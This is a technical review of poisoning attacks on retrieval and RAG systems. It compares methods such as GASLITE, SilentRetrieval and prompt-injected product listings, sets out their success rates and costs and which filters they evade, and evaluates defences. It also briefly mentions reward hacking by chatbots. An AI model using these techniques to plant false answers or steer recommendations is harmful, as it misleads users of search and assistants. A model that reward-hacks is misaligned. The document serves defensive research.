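The full test also reindexed the edited listings, so an edit could make a product lose its place among the ten. The table shows percentages averaged across BM25 and a dense retriever. Without an attack, every product ranked tenth after reranking. "Frozen" means the test assumed that retrieval succeeded.

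| Attack | Retrieved | In the first five after reranking | Recommended | Recommended, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instruction | 59.3 | 20.5 | 14.8 | 43.5 |
| CORE-Review | 92.3 | 61.3 | 46.8 | 55.0 |
| CORE-Reason | 94.8 | 67.5 | 53.5 | 49.5 |
| TAP | 88.3 | 43.0 | 40.3 | 56.8 |
| StealthRank | 76.8 | 4.8 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| RAF | 76.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| STS | 71.3 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

About a fifth of the edited listings dropped out at retrieval. The fixed instruction was weakened most because it adds the same text to every product, whatever the query, which makes the listing less similar to the query. Of the four stronger attacks, only CORE-Reason did better in the full pipeline than in the frozen test. Its added text tends to repeat the query several times, so it gets some of the benefit of query stuffing at the first stage.

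The gradient attacks had already scored below 3% in the frozen test, so retrieval can't be the main reason they failed, although the paper describes them as collapsing before they reach the generator. They failed even with the advantage of being optimized against the same Qwen3-8B model that did the reranking and wrote the recommendations. Using one model for both jobs limits what the study shows about the stronger attacks, since wording that works on the reranker may work on the generator for the same reason.

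### SilentRetrieval against a cross-encoder

Reranking weakened SilentRetrieval, the attack that starts from the passage already ranked first, much less than it weakened the attacks in Nie and colleagues' study. Qian built the passages to attack Contriever, then added a small MiniLM cross-encoder, BM25, or both to the pipeline. "Adaptive" passages also target the added stages. The last column shows how often the language model endorsed the false answer.

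| Pipeline | First five (%) | First ten (%) | False answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever alone | 76.8 | 84.6 | 57.5 |
| With BM25 | 68.1 | 79.2 | 52.3 |
| With the cross-encoder | 62.4 | 73.2 | 46.8 |
| With both | 54.7 | 67.3 | 41.5 |
| With the cross-encoder, adaptive | not reported | 79.4 | 51.2 |
| With both, adaptive | not reported | 71.6 | 44.1 |

The adaptive attack adds the cross-encoder's score to its objective:

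$$\lambda_1 s_{bi}(q,d) + \lambda_2 s_{ce}(q,d) - \lambda_3 \max\big(0,\ \text{PPL}(d) - 50\big)$$

Here $s_{bi}$ is the retriever's score and $s_{ce}$ is the cross-encoder's. Against the full pipeline, the attack also rewards word overlap with the query, to raise the passage's BM25 score. The attack recovered 6.2 of the 11.4 points lost when the cross-encoder was added, and 4.3 of the 17.3 points lost when both the cross-encoder and BM25 were added. Building a passage took 42 minutes in the first case and 51 in the second, instead of 15.

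Qian tested this recovery only with attacks optimized against the same kind of cross-encoder that the system used. Larger rerankers also blocked more of the ordinary passages. MonoT5-base, which has ten times as many parameters, reduced the top-ten rate to 68.4%, but nobody has tested the adaptive attack on it.

### Barrier or help

Studies disagree about whether rerankers hinder or help attackers, partly because the attacked text starts at different ranks. Qian's passages were built to rank high on the retriever, so a reranker could lower them much more than it could raise them. The shopping study started with the product in last place, so a reranker could only raise it or leave it there. Even a reranker that shuffled the list at random would seem to hinder the attacker in the first study and help in the second. Running the same passage through the same reranker from several starting ranks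 would show how much of the difference starting rank explains.

It can't explain all of it, because CORE-Review, CORE-Reason and the fixed instruction also moved products that the reranker had placed last in a clean run. These texts contain something that can influence the reranker, such as a favourable review or an instruction to change the ranking criterion. A trigger optimized only for a dense retriever lacks this advantage, because a cross-encoder doesn't use the vector that the trigger was built to move and is much less likely to treat disconnected topical words as an answer.

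The type of reranker also matters, because only an LLM reranker has a ranking prompt that a document can override. CRCP and the adaptive version of SilentRetrieval instead succeed by directly raising the cross-encoder's relevance score. Adding a reranker is therefore most useful against attackers who did not plan for one.

A reranker can also help the attacker at the generation stage. In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Qwen3-8B, used as a reranker, was more likely to promote an attacked product when the product came tenth in its input than when it came sixth. When the same model wrote recommendations, it favoured the earlier position. A reranker that moves the product from the end of the list to the front therefore also makes the generator more likely to choose it.

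### From the first few results to the answer

In Qian's standard setup, the language model receives the first five passages. The ratio of false answers to adversarial passages in the first five was between 75% and 77% for all four pipelines without an adaptive attack. Reranking and BM25 thus reduced false answers by keeping adversarial passages out of the first five, and had almost no effect on how often the passages that remained there led to false answers.

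Some of these false answers may not be due to the attack. When Qian left out the sentence with the false claim, the GPT-4 judge still counted 21.3% of answers as endorsing the claim. The targets were invented answers, so this rate should have been much lower. The judge may have made mistakes, or the model may have given some of those answers anyway.

The answers came from Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had also written the false sentences. With three other models of similar age, the success rate was between 48.6% and 54.2%. The attack often failed on well-established facts such as the speed of light, where the model relied on its training. Genuine passages also weakened the attack. Enlarging the collection to 21 million passages lowered the answer success rate by 16 points, more than it lowered the top-ten rate.

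A system can use this competition deliberately through *passage isolation*, in which the language model answers from each passage separately and the most common answer is returned. With five passages, this lowered SilentRetrieval's answer success rate from 57.5% to 38.2%. One false passage can't decide the result if the other four agree, so the remaining successes presumably come from questions on which the genuine passages gave different answers or none. Using ten passages and adding BM25 and the cross-encoder lowered the rate to 21.3%, the same as without the false sentence, but answering took 11 times as long.

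Ben-Tov and Sharif also measured the effect on answers in their OpenWebUI test, where the application retrieved adversarial passages for 13 of the 20 questions about Harry Potter. GPT-4o-mini portrayed Harry negatively in seven of its 20 answers (35%). It never did so before the poisoning or when the planted message had no trigger. So roughly half of the successful retrievals changed the answer. The attacker's goal was less specific than Qian's, since any negative portrayal counted and the model didn't have to repeat a particular claim.

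### Live search products

A non-exhaustive search found no published tests of retriever-optimized passages on a live search product. Such a test would require planting adversarial text on the public web, where ordinary users could come across it. The researcher would also have to guess which embedding model the product uses, if it uses one. Existing tests skip retrieval, simulate the web, or use text that isn't optimized for a retriever.

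Two studies from 2024 directed LLM search tools to their own pages, so the pages did not have to compete for rank. In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) created web pages for invented cameras and asked Bing Copilot to recommend one, naming their own domain in the query. Bing recommended the invented camera 34.0% of the time, and 59.4% once its page contained a hidden instruction. The rate for real cameras from established brands was 57.9%. Pfrommer and colleagues gave an online model from Perplexity the addresses of their pages. They repeated the added text 15 times on each page so that at least one copy would probably survive chunking. The text raised the promoted products by almost three places in lists of eight, compared with five places on GPT-4 Turbo, the model it was written for.

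Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied agents that run many web searches and write a report. Their attacker adds a sentence to a forum thread or wiki page that the agents already retrieve for many questions on a topic, rather than trying to get a new page ranked highly. The researchers inserted the sentence into intercepted search results, so they didn't change the live web. When they altered one page in tests on three open systems, the agent received the sentence in 57% to 76% of runs. In those runs, the report mentioned the attacker's product 38% to 51% of the time. The abstract gives the second range as a share of all reports, but the detailed results give it as a share of runs where the agent received the sentence, which would put the overall rate between about 22% and 39%. The team could not fully test OpenAI's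 and Google's agents without planting text on the live web.

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran the largest live test in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*. They published ordinary articles on sites that AI search products often cite, and used subheadings, questions and answers, and statistics to make the articles more likely to be cited. Within seven days, eight of ten products, including ChatGPT, Google AI and Perplexity, cited an article about a concept the researchers had made up.

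An invented concept is an easy target because no other page discusses it. Once a product began citing the articles, 62.9% of its answers about the concept cited one, and 32.2% repeated a distinctive phrase or number from them. For an opinion topic that other sites already covered, the figures were 18.8% and 3.5%. Chang and colleagues' prefixes also worked best on queries for which the genuine documents were weak matches.

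The choice of website mattered at least as much as the text. In five comparisons on obscure topics, a single article on a frequently cited site always appeared in the answers before a matching article on a rarely cited one. In one of these, the researchers published 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress site, and no product cited any of them within a week. Laboratory tests of corpus poisoning leave out this obstacle because they put the adversarial passage directly into the index.

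Removing the text is also harder on the live web. Liu and colleagues deleted all their articles after 11 days, but several products were still citing them, and Doubao, a Chinese AI search product, did so until the test ended four days later, probably because these products still held stored copies. Only the search company can remove a deleted page from its index.

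## Detection filters and robust training

Besides adding a reranker or BM25, a search company can defend against adversarial passages by rejecting suspicious ones before indexing or by training its ranking model to resist attacks. However, a filter may reject genuine passages, and a retrained model may rank ordinary passages less accurately.

### Perplexity filters

Gradient attacks tend to produce strings of unrelated words, which a language model finds improbable. A perplexity filter calculates

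$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i \mid t_{<i})\Big)$$

for a passage of $n$ tokens and rejects the passage if the result exceeds a threshold. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/50, for example, the perplexity is 50.

Ben-Tov and Sharif set the threshold at the highest perplexity among genuine passages, so their filter rejected none of them. This threshold is lenient because one odd passage, such as a list of part numbers, can raise it. But a stricter threshold can delete many genuine passages from a large collection. Rejecting 0.1% of those in MS MARCO would delete about 8,800.

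Even the lenient filter worked against ordinary GASLITE passages. Without it, they had reached 70.4% of concept queries on E5. Ben-Tov and Sharif then tried versions of the attack with more natural text or shorter triggers, which kept most of their success after filtering. The passages that get through can still be nonsense to a human reader. For example, one built to rank for questions about Harry Potter contains the false claim that he has not been in any books.

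A perplexity filter is even less useful against attacks that start from fluent text. SilentRetrieval limits the perplexity of its text, and CRAFT uses a language model to write its sentences.

### Norm filters

A norm filter rejects passages whose vectors are longer than those of any genuine passage. It can help only with dot-product retrievers.

On Contriever-MS, the filter caught the ordinary GASLITE passages, which had a 99.9% success rate before filtering. The version that penalizes long vectors had a 9.6% success rate, which filtering did not reduce, while older attacks fell to about 0%. Success dropped sharply once the vectors were about as short as the longest vectors of genuine passages.

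Without a filter, a single passage from the older HotFlip attack reached an average of 27.5% of concept queries on Contriever-MS. This contradicts Ben-Tov and Sharif's description of their adapted attacks as more successful after filtering than older attacks were before it.

### Classifiers and false alarms

Copied queries and stray sentences can have normal perplexity and vectors, so Tamber and Lin trained two classifiers to recognize them. They trained both on passages with copied queries or keywords. They also trained one on relevant passages with random sentences added, and the other on relevant passages with hateful sentences added.

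The classifier trained on random sentences missed at most 2.2% of copied queries and about 1% of inserted sentences on most datasets. On TREC-COVID, a collection of medical papers, it missed 8.9% of random sentences and 12.7% of hateful ones. The other classifier was much worse at recognizing sentences unlike those in its training data, missing 12% to 26% of random ones. Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that such classifiers do worse on attacks they were not trained on.

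The random-sentence classifier also flagged 1.16% of the genuine passages in MS MARCO, or about 102,600 passages. If an attacker had inserted ten passages and the classifier caught them all, only about one in 10,000 flagged passages would be adversarial. Checking only the passages that a query returns would be less wasteful. If the false-alarm rate is the same for those passages, a system that returns ten results would lose one genuine passage in about every nine queries. On FiQA, whose texts include informal posts and swear words, the false-alarm rate was 3.2% for this classifier and 12.6% for the one trained on hateful sentences.

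A RAG system can also look for signs of poisoning across all the documents it has retrieved. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE, which uses the language model's gradients to find the words that most influence its answer. TRACE raises an alarm if the same influential words recur in several documents. With a balanced setting, which requires a phrase to recur in four of five documents, it caught about 88% of poisoned sets and raised false alarms on 13% of clean ones. The false-alarm rate was 39% in a small test where at least three genuine documents supported the same answer. One adversarial passage can't trigger the alarm by itself at this setting, and TRACE doesn't change the ranking.

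### A certificate against synonym swaps

The other approach is to change the ranker. A defence that works against known attacks may fail against new ones, so Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) sought a mathematical guarantee in *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models*. A ranker has *certified top-K robustness* on a list of results if no document outside the top *K* can enter it when an attacker replaces any or all of the document's words with synonyms.

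Their method, CertDR, makes many copies of a document, replaces each word at random with one of its close neighbours in meaning, and averages the scores:

$$\bar f(q,d) = \mathbb{E}_{R}\big[f(q,R)\big]$$

where $R$ is a random copy and the scores lie between 0 and 1. An attacker's synonym has many of the same neighbours as the original word, so swapping one for the other has a limited effect on the average. Let $r_w$ be the smallest share of neighbours that word $w$ has in common with any of its synonyms. Wu and colleagues prove that no combination of swaps can raise the average score by more than

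$$o_d = 1 - \prod_{w \in d} r_w$$

The list is therefore certified if the gap between the documents at ranks *K* and *K* + 1 exceeds the largest $o_d$ among the documents below rank *K*.

Suppose the tenth document scores 0.85 and the eleventh 0.55, a gap of 0.30. If each lower document has 20 replaceable words, each with an $r_w$ of 0.99, swaps can add at most 1 − 0.99²⁰ = 0.18, and the first ten results are safe. If one of the lower documents has 40 such words, the limit rises to 0.33 and the list gets no certificate. The method estimates the averages from 1,000 random copies, so it also requires a margin for sampling error, and the certificate holds with 95% confidence.

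The guarantee covers only swaps from a synonym list that the defender knows, not added triggers, inserted sentences or copied queries. It also doesn't show that the first *K* documents are relevant enough to be ranked there.

Smoothing makes the ranking worse. Wu and colleagues measured this with *mean reciprocal rank* (MRR), the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant document. On MS MARCO documents, MRR in the first ten results fell from 0.443 to 0.364 with extra training on randomly altered documents, and to 0.226 without it.

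### Training on attacked documents

*Adversarial training* adds attacked documents to a model's training data. In its plain form it often reduces ranking quality on normal documents. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models*, tried to avoid this by giving the two goals separate losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{nat} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{adv}$$

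The first loss trains the model to rank relevant passages above irrelevant ones. The second penalizes differences between the model's ranking of a clean list and its ranking of the same list after PRADA-style synonym swaps. The second loss requires no relevance labels because the model's clean ranking serves as the reference.

In one version, the second loss is the negative log-probability of the clean order given the scores after the attack. Suppose the clean order is A, B, C, and the scores after an attack on C are 2, 1 and 1.5. The probability of the clean order is then

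$$\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+e^{1}+e^{1.5}} \cdot \frac{e^{1}}{e^{1}+e^{1.5}} \approx 0.19$$

and the loss is 1.65. If the model learns to give the attacked C a score of 0, the loss falls to 0.72.

Liu and colleagues attacked nine passages for each of 1,000 MS MARCO queries. The table gives their results for a BERT reranker with the version of their method in which the fewest passages rose in the ranking. "Random synonyms" means training on randomly altered copies.

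| Training | MRR, clean lists | MRR, attacked lists | Attacked passages that rise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.383 | 0.323 | 92.1 |
| Random synonyms | 0.371 | 0.332 | 63.2 |
| CertDR | 0.320 | 0.303 | 56.9 |
| Plain adversarial training | 0.374 | 0.345 | 55.1 |
| Perturbation-invariant training | 0.389 | 0.373 | 36.1 |

(CertDR's last figure covers only queries whose lists had a certificate.)

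The new method improved the ranking under attack and also slightly improved the clean ranking. But more than a third of the attacked passages still rose in the ranking, and the test used the same kind of attack as the training. Liu and colleagues left other attacks to later work.

### Teaching a model to discount inserted text

Tamber and Lin had the same aim with content injection, and their results show how large the loss in ranking quality can be. They fine-tuned the retriever BGE-base on MS MARCO to move passages with inserted text away from the query. For query $q_i$ and its relevant passage $p_i$, the loss is

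$$-\log \frac{e^{\,q_i\cdot p_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\,q_i\cdot p_j/\tau} + \sum_j e^{\,q_i\cdot x_j/\tau'} + \sum_j e^{\,q_i\cdot y_j/\tau'}}$$

where the $x_j$ are relevant passages with stray sentences and the $y_j$ are irrelevant passages with copied queries or keywords. The constant $\tau$ is 0.01, and $\tau'$ controls the strength of the defence. Small changes in $\tau'$ matter a great deal. For an adversarial passage with a similarity of 0.8, raising $\tau'$ from 0.01 to 0.011 makes its term in the loss about 1,400 times smaller.

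The first two columns of figures show how often an altered passage reached the top five on the TREC 2019 queries. The other columns show nDCG@10. All figures are percentages.

| Version of BGE-base | Copied query | Random sentence | TREC 2019 | FiQA | SciFact | Climate-FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.3 | 36.5 | 70.2 | 40.6 | 74.1 | 31.2 |
| Fine-tuned, no adversarial passages | not reported | not reported | 70.9 | 39.6 | 74.6 | 23.6 |
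| Defended, τ′ = 0.01 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 70.9 | 25.8 | 63.8 | 16.9 |
| Defended, τ′ = 0.011 | 2.6 | 5.8 | 71.0 | 30.8 | 69.1 | 18.3 |

The defence does not appear to lower the score on TREC 2019, whose passages come from the same collection as the training data. On FiQA, the stronger defence lowers the score by 14.8 points, of which 13.8 come from the adversarial passages and the rest from the additional MS MARCO training. On Climate-FEVER, a set of claims about the climate, the additional MS MARCO training accounts for about half of the loss. Testing the defended retriever only on data like its training set would therefore miss most of the loss.

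Tamber and Lin added two instructions to the prompt for LLM relevance judges. The judge had to give a 0 to passages with harmful content unrelated to the query, and could not give the top score of 3 to passages with random content. On TREC 2019, the share of passages with hateful sentences that scored at least 2 fell from 76.9% to 16.9%, and the share of passages with random sentences that scored 3 fell from 34.6% to 8.4%. The judge's average error compared with human ratings, on the four-point scale, rose from 0.56 to 0.64 on the 2019 queries and from 0.46 to 0.56 on the 2020 queries.

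### Five attacks on the same models

Most of these defences are tested against an attack much like the one in their training data. In February 2026, Tamber and colleagues tested how well robustness to one attack carries over to others. They trained a retriever based on E5, a cross-encoder based on Qwen3-0.6B, and a *reward model*, which scores a chatbot's answers while the chatbot is being trained. All three assign scores to texts, so almost the same attacks and defences apply to each.

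Three of the five attacks edit a bad text step by step, using crude edits (such as deleting letters and repeating words), HotFlip swaps, or word swaps that are plausible in context according to a language model. The other two insert an unrelated sentence or a copy of the query, though inserting the query doesn't apply to reward models.

The training variants follow the attacks. For crude edits, HotFlip swaps and inserted sentences, the researchers make one change to a training text $d$ and penalize any rise in its score $s$:

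$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{rank} + w\cdot\max\big(0,\ s(q,d^{adv}) - s(q,d)\big)^2$$

If a change raises the score from 0.3 to 0.5, the penalty before weighting is 0.04, and if the score falls, there is no penalty. If the query is copied into an irrelevant passage, that passage must not outscore a relevant one. Another variant, *projected gradient descent* (PGD), shifts the vectors of the input tokens instead of changing the words. A fifth variant trains the model to give paraphrases similar scores, and a combined variant uses all the methods except paraphrase training.

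The table shows attack success rates against the reranker in percent, with the average number of editing steps in brackets. A failed attempt counts as 512 steps. Edited passages and passages with a copied query had to rank first among 100 candidates, while an inserted sentence only had to raise the passage's score.

| Training | Crude edits | HotFlip swaps | Plausible swaps | Sentence inserted | Query inserted | Average nDCG@10 |
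|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.2 (122) | 97.9 (62) | 93.8 (88) | 21.1 | 3.1 | 61.5 |
| Crude edits | 75.6 (270) | 95.2 (106) | 90.7 (115) | 23.0 | 3.1 | 62.1 |
| HotFlip | 85.2 (202) | 88.3 (178) | 91.4 (111) | 21.8 | 3.0 | 61.5 |
| PGD | 91.1 (168) | 97.6 (76) | 94.9 (91) | 20.1 | 3.3 | 62.2 |
| Inserted text | 96.2 (112) | 100 (52) | 95.9 (83) | 0.2 | 0.03 | 61.9 |
| Paraphrases | 95.9 (114) | 98.3 (55) | 94.5 (88) | 21.1 | 2.6 | 62.3 |
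| Combined | 80.8 (273) | 94.5 (151) | 92.4 (116) | 0.3 | 0.03 | 62.4 |

Training on inserted text nearly eliminated successful insertions but made the reranker slightly easier to attack with swaps. HotFlip training did almost nothing against insertions. The combined model kept most of the benefit of each variant.

None of the variants was trained on plausible swaps, so the results for those swaps are the clearest test of an unseen attack. Combined training raised the average number of steps from 88 to 116, but the attack still succeeded 92.4% of the time. On the reward model, the average rose from 49 to 83 steps, and success fell only from 99.3% to 97.0%.

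The retriever gained less from combined training, which cut the success rate of inserted sentences from 31.2% to 10.4%. HotFlip and plausible swaps still succeeded every time, though HotFlip needed 24 steps instead of 16. A retriever encodes a passage without the query, which may make off-topic sentences harder to detect.

Tamber and colleagues also report correlations between the strength of each kind of training and robustness. These can make the benefits look larger than they are, because they measure how consistently robustness rose with training strength, not how much it rose. For the retriever, the strength of training on crude edits had a correlation of 0.87 with robustness to HotFlip, yet medium-strength training raised the average number of HotFlip steps only from 16 to 20.

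The high success rates partly reflect a large search budget. Each attack could test 256 edited texts per step for up to 512 steps, or about 131,000 in total. When the limit was 8,192 texts, training on crude edits appeared to protect the retriever much better. Many earlier tests may also have overstated how well defences work because their search budgets were too small.

These tests target one known query at a time, a setting in which GASLITE had already succeeded against every undefended retriever. The extra robustness might matter more against attacks on a whole concept, which have less room for error because one passage must work for many queries, but Tamber and colleagues did not test those attacks.

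A chatbot trained with a reward model can itself be the attacker, since it may learn to produce answers that score well without being good (*reward hacking*). Tamber and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a standard reward model and with the combined one. In one pair of runs, a judging model rated the answers from the chatbot trained with the combined model better in 46.3% of comparisons and those from the other chatbot better in 42.6%, with the rest tied. Training with the combined model also kept the chatbot closer to its original behaviour.

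Combined training didn't reduce average search quality. Average nDCG@10 over 12 test sets rose from 57.0% to 57.7% for the retriever and from 61.5% to 62.4% for the reranker, while the reward model's accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.9%. Tamber and Lin's earlier experiment found losses, but the training data may explain much of the difference. The newer models trained on four datasets instead of one, and all four also appear among the 12 test sets. The main drawback was the computation required. Combined training took about 20 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor for the retriever and 40 hours on four for the reranker.

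## What attacks cost and how far reported success rates compare

One person with one graphics card can run most of these attacks. The table lists the resources needed for attacks that insert new passages. "Requests" are calls to a model that someone else runs.

| Attack | Access needed | Cost per passage | Processor | Requests per passage | Passages inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query stuffing | none | almost nothing | any | 0 | 1 per known query |
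| HotFlip, 2023 code | weights | 4 hours | L40 | 0 | 1 to 50 for all queries |
| HotFlip, centroid version | weights | 15 minutes | L40 | 0 | 1 to 50 for all queries |
| GASLITE | weights | about 55 minutes | RTX 3090 | 0 | 1 per known query, 10 per concept, 100 for all queries |
| Prefix search, paid interface | vectors | $0.21 to $0.76 | | up to 150,000 | 1 per known query |
| Prefix search, open model | vectors | 1.6 to 7.6 minutes | H100 | 0 | 1 per known query |
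| SilentRetrieval | weights | 15 minutes | | 0 | 1 per known query |
| SilentRetrieval, reranker also targeted | retriever's weights, reranker's scores | 42 minutes | | 0 | 1 per known query |
| SilentRetrieval, reranker and BM25 also targeted | the same, plus a word-overlap score | 51 minutes | | 0 | 1 per known query |

Chang and colleagues report a price of $0.21 for both OpenAI's and Voyage's embedding models, and $0.76 for Alibaba's. Providers usually charge by the amount of text, so a longer message would cost more. The requests go to the embedding provider, not to the search system under attack, so its operator cannot see them. The provider, however, could notice 150,000 texts that differ only in their first ten tokens.

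### One attack, several run times

Published times for HotFlip range from eight minutes to four hours. The faster version by Li and colleagues takes 15 minutes. At the 0.06 seconds per round they give, 5,000 rounds take only five of those minutes, so preparation, such as embedding and clustering the queries, probably takes most of the other ten. An attacker who builds 50 passages could presumably do that preparation only once for all of them.

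Ben-Tov and Sharif stopped HotFlip after 4,000 seconds per passage, while GASLITE needed about 80% of that time. Qian timed new implementations of both and found HotFlip faster, at eight minutes compared with 18 for GASLITE.

The number of texts embedded is a fairer measure of computation than run time because it doesn't depend on the processor. The prefix search embeds up to 150,000 texts, while GASLITE embeds up to about 256,000 and also makes 5,000 gradient calculations. On Contriever, the prefix search took 1.6 minutes on an H100, or about 1,560 texts per second. GASLITE processed about 77 texts per second on E5, a model of the same size, using the much slower RTX 3090. Most of the gap in run time therefore seems to come from the hardware and code rather than the amount of searching.

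### Attacks that use up rankings

An attacker who edits documents and sees only ranked lists is limited mainly by access to the target's rankings. PRADA trains its surrogate on the target's rankings for MS MARCO's test queries, then uses up to 50 more rankings per document, or 20 per passage, to check its swaps. If a live search engine took a day to index each change, 50 checks would take 50 days.

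EMPRA did best with an imitation model trained on the target's rankings for 6,837 queries, but 200 queries were enough for most of its success. CRAFT probably needs far more rankings before it can produce a usable sentence. Bigdeli and colleagues built its training data from 1,000 queries with ten documents each. If each document has five places for a new sentence, testing one sentence in each place would take 50,000 rankings, and CRAFT tests several sentences and retries when they fail. The attacker builds this training data only once, whereas PRADA has to start its word swaps again for every document.

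### Getting the passages accepted

The table leaves out the work of getting text into the collection. Qian asked three volunteers with Wikipedia editing experience whether passages would survive a first review. They thought 78% of SilentRetrieval's passages would, compared with 34% for PoisonedRAG and 12% for HotFlip. At those rates, getting ten passages onto the site would take about 13 submissions with SilentRetrieval or 83 with HotFlip. The study had only 50 passages per attack, and nobody submitted them to Wikipedia, where editors would also see the page history and the account behind the edit.

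Inserting one passage per query can also add up to many passages. The main SilentRetrieval test inserted one for each of its 3,452 target queries into a collection of 361,000 passages, a poisoning rate of almost 1%. By comparison, GASLITE inserted ten passages for a concept, about 0.0001% of MS MARCO.

### A thousand queries or one concept

Suppose an attacker wants a message to appear for 1,000 different queries about one subject in a system that searches MS MARCO with GTE-ModernBERT. Researchers have tested both the prefix search and GASLITE on this retriever.

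An attacker who targets 1,000 queries with one prefix each inserts 1,000 passages. Finding each prefix takes 2.3 minutes on an H100, or 38 hours in total. If the system used OpenAI's embedding model instead, the attacker would pay $210 for up to 150 million requests. On MS MARCO, prefixes somewhat longer than the default put the passage in the top five results for more than 80% of queries. At that rate, the attacker's message would appear in the top five for over 800 of the 1,000 queries.

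With GASLITE, the attacker inserts ten passages. Each takes at most 4,000 seconds to generate on an RTX 3090, so all ten take at most about 11 hours. They reached the top ten results for an average of 53.5% of unseen concept queries on this retriever, or about 535 of the 1,000.

| | 1,000 prefixes | 10 GASLITE passages |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the collection | 0.011% | 0.0001% |
| Computing time | 38 hours, H100 | 11 hours, RTX 3090 |
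| Queries reached | over 800, first five | about 535, first ten |
| Queries the attacker must know | all 1,000 | a sample |

The prefixes reach more queries and rank higher than GASLITE's passages, but the attacker needs a hundred times as many passages and has to know every query. GASLITE's passages would work for roughly half of the queries the attacker didn't anticipate. The prefix attack would need fewer passages if many of the 1,000 queries were rewordings of one another, since one prefix can cover several paraphrases.

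GASLITE loses its advantage if the queries cover many subjects. For 100 concepts with ten queries each, it would also need 1,000 passages, and one RTX 3090 would take 46 days to build them. The prefix search would still take 38 hours, because its running time depends only on the number of queries.

### The same attack under two measures

Success rates are even harder to compare than run times. Each row below gives two results for the same attack, with one part of the test changed.

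| What changes | Attack and target | One result (%) | Another result (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required rise | PRADA, BERT reranker, bottom five documents | 78.9 rise at all | 9.6 reach the first ten |
| Value of *k* | GASLITE, E5, any query, 100 passages | 9.5 in the first ten | 56.0 in the first hundred |
| Queries and number of passages | GASLITE, E5, first ten | 100 for a known query, 1 passage | 70.4 for unseen concept queries, 10 passages |
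| Starting rank | EMPRA, MiniLM, first ten | 95.6 from ranks 51–100 | 64.9 from the last five |
| Invalid outputs | Task-changing injection, Gemma-3-27B, lists | 94.9 of valid answers | 5.9 of all lists |
| Scoring of answers | Joint-GCG, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 78.4 contain the false answer | 62.8 endorse it |

(The 5.9% assumes that the study ran its usual 4,096 lists.)

If one paper reported only the left-hand result and another reported only the right-hand result, they would seem to describe different attacks. Converting one result into the other requires each document's final rank, which papers rarely publish.

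### How the cutoff changes the winner

Ben-Tov and Sharif attacked E5 with both query stuffing and HotFlip, using the same known queries. Their percentages correspond to these counts out of 51 queries:

| Attack | In the first ten | Ranked first | Average cosine with the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query stuffing | 30 | 14 | 0.881 |
| HotFlip | 18 | 17 | 0.841 |

Stuffing is clearly better if the attacker needs a place in the first ten results. HotFlip is slightly better if only first place counts, though its lead of three queries could be chance. The more reliable difference is that 17 of HotFlip's 18 successes were first places, compared with 14 of stuffing's 30. HotFlip's similarities also varied much more from query to query. Its passages seem either to work very well or to fail, perhaps depending on how badly the optimized tokens are damaged when they are converted to text.

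The cutoff can also change how retrievers compare. In GASLITE's attack on arbitrary queries, Arctic seemed about twice as vulnerable as E5 in the first ten results (18.6% and 9.5%), but the two were almost equal in the first hundred (58.0% and 56.0%). The smaller cutoff is more relevant to a system that shows ten results, and the larger one to a system that passes a hundred candidates to a reranker.

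### Any rise at all

The rank-improvement rate needs a baseline, because even random edits can raise many documents. Wu and colleagues replaced the first 50 words of web documents with random words, and 65.9% of the documents rose. Replacing the last 50 words raised only 10.7%, and replacing the first 20 words of short passages raised 9.3%. It isn't clear why random words at the start of web documents helped so many of them, but a rate of 60% or 70% on this test is not evidence that an attack is clever.

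The top-ten rate depends heavily on the documents' starting ranks. PRADA's test documents came from ranks 11 to 100, one from each group of ten. The document from the first group needs to gain at most ten places to enter the top ten, while the one from the last group needs to gain at least 81. The paper averages its success rate over all nine documents, which hides this difference.

### Tokens, test queries and luck

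Zhong and colleagues tested HotFlip by feeding its tokens directly to the retriever. Ben-Tov and Sharif also tested it as text, but even those results may be too high because their test did not treat HotFlip's placeholder tokens as ordinary characters.

Small test sets make some comparisons less precise than they look. In the HotFlip reproduction by Li and colleagues, every success rate from a single run for 50 passages on MS MARCO is a multiple of 1/43, so they probably used the 43 queries of the 2019 TREC track, although their dataset table lists 6,980 queries.

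When the attacker inserts only one passage, chance in the search also affects the result. The centroid version of HotFlip averaged 73.1% on Contriever with a standard deviation of 19.9 points, so a single run could easily have given 55% or 90%.

### Five attacks under one set of rules

Running all the attacks in the same test is the best way to avoid these problems. Qian tested them this way on Contriever and Natural Questions, using one adversarial passage per known query and Llama-2-7B-Chat to generate the answers. "Contains" is the share of answers that include the false claim as a string. "Endorses" is the share that GPT-4 classified as supporting the claim, so it should exclude answers that mention the claim only to reject it.

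| Attack | First ten (%) | Contains (%) | Endorses (%) | Perplexity | Minutes per passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 72.3 | 51.2 | 38.4 | 847 | 8 |
| PoisonedRAG | 78.6 | 64.3 | 48.2 | 413 | 12 |
| GASLITE | 76.8 | 58.7 | 44.1 | 39 | 18 |
| Joint-GCG | 81.2 | 78.4 | 62.8 | 156 | 35 |
| SilentRetrieval | 84.6 | 68.9 | 57.5 | 32 | 15 |

The original papers report success rates of 97% for PoisonedRAG and almost 100% for Joint-GCG. PoisonedRAG injected five passages per query and judged success by string matching. The number of passages alone can make a large difference. SilentRetrieval's rate of endorsed answers rose from 57.5% with one passage per query to 69.2% with three.

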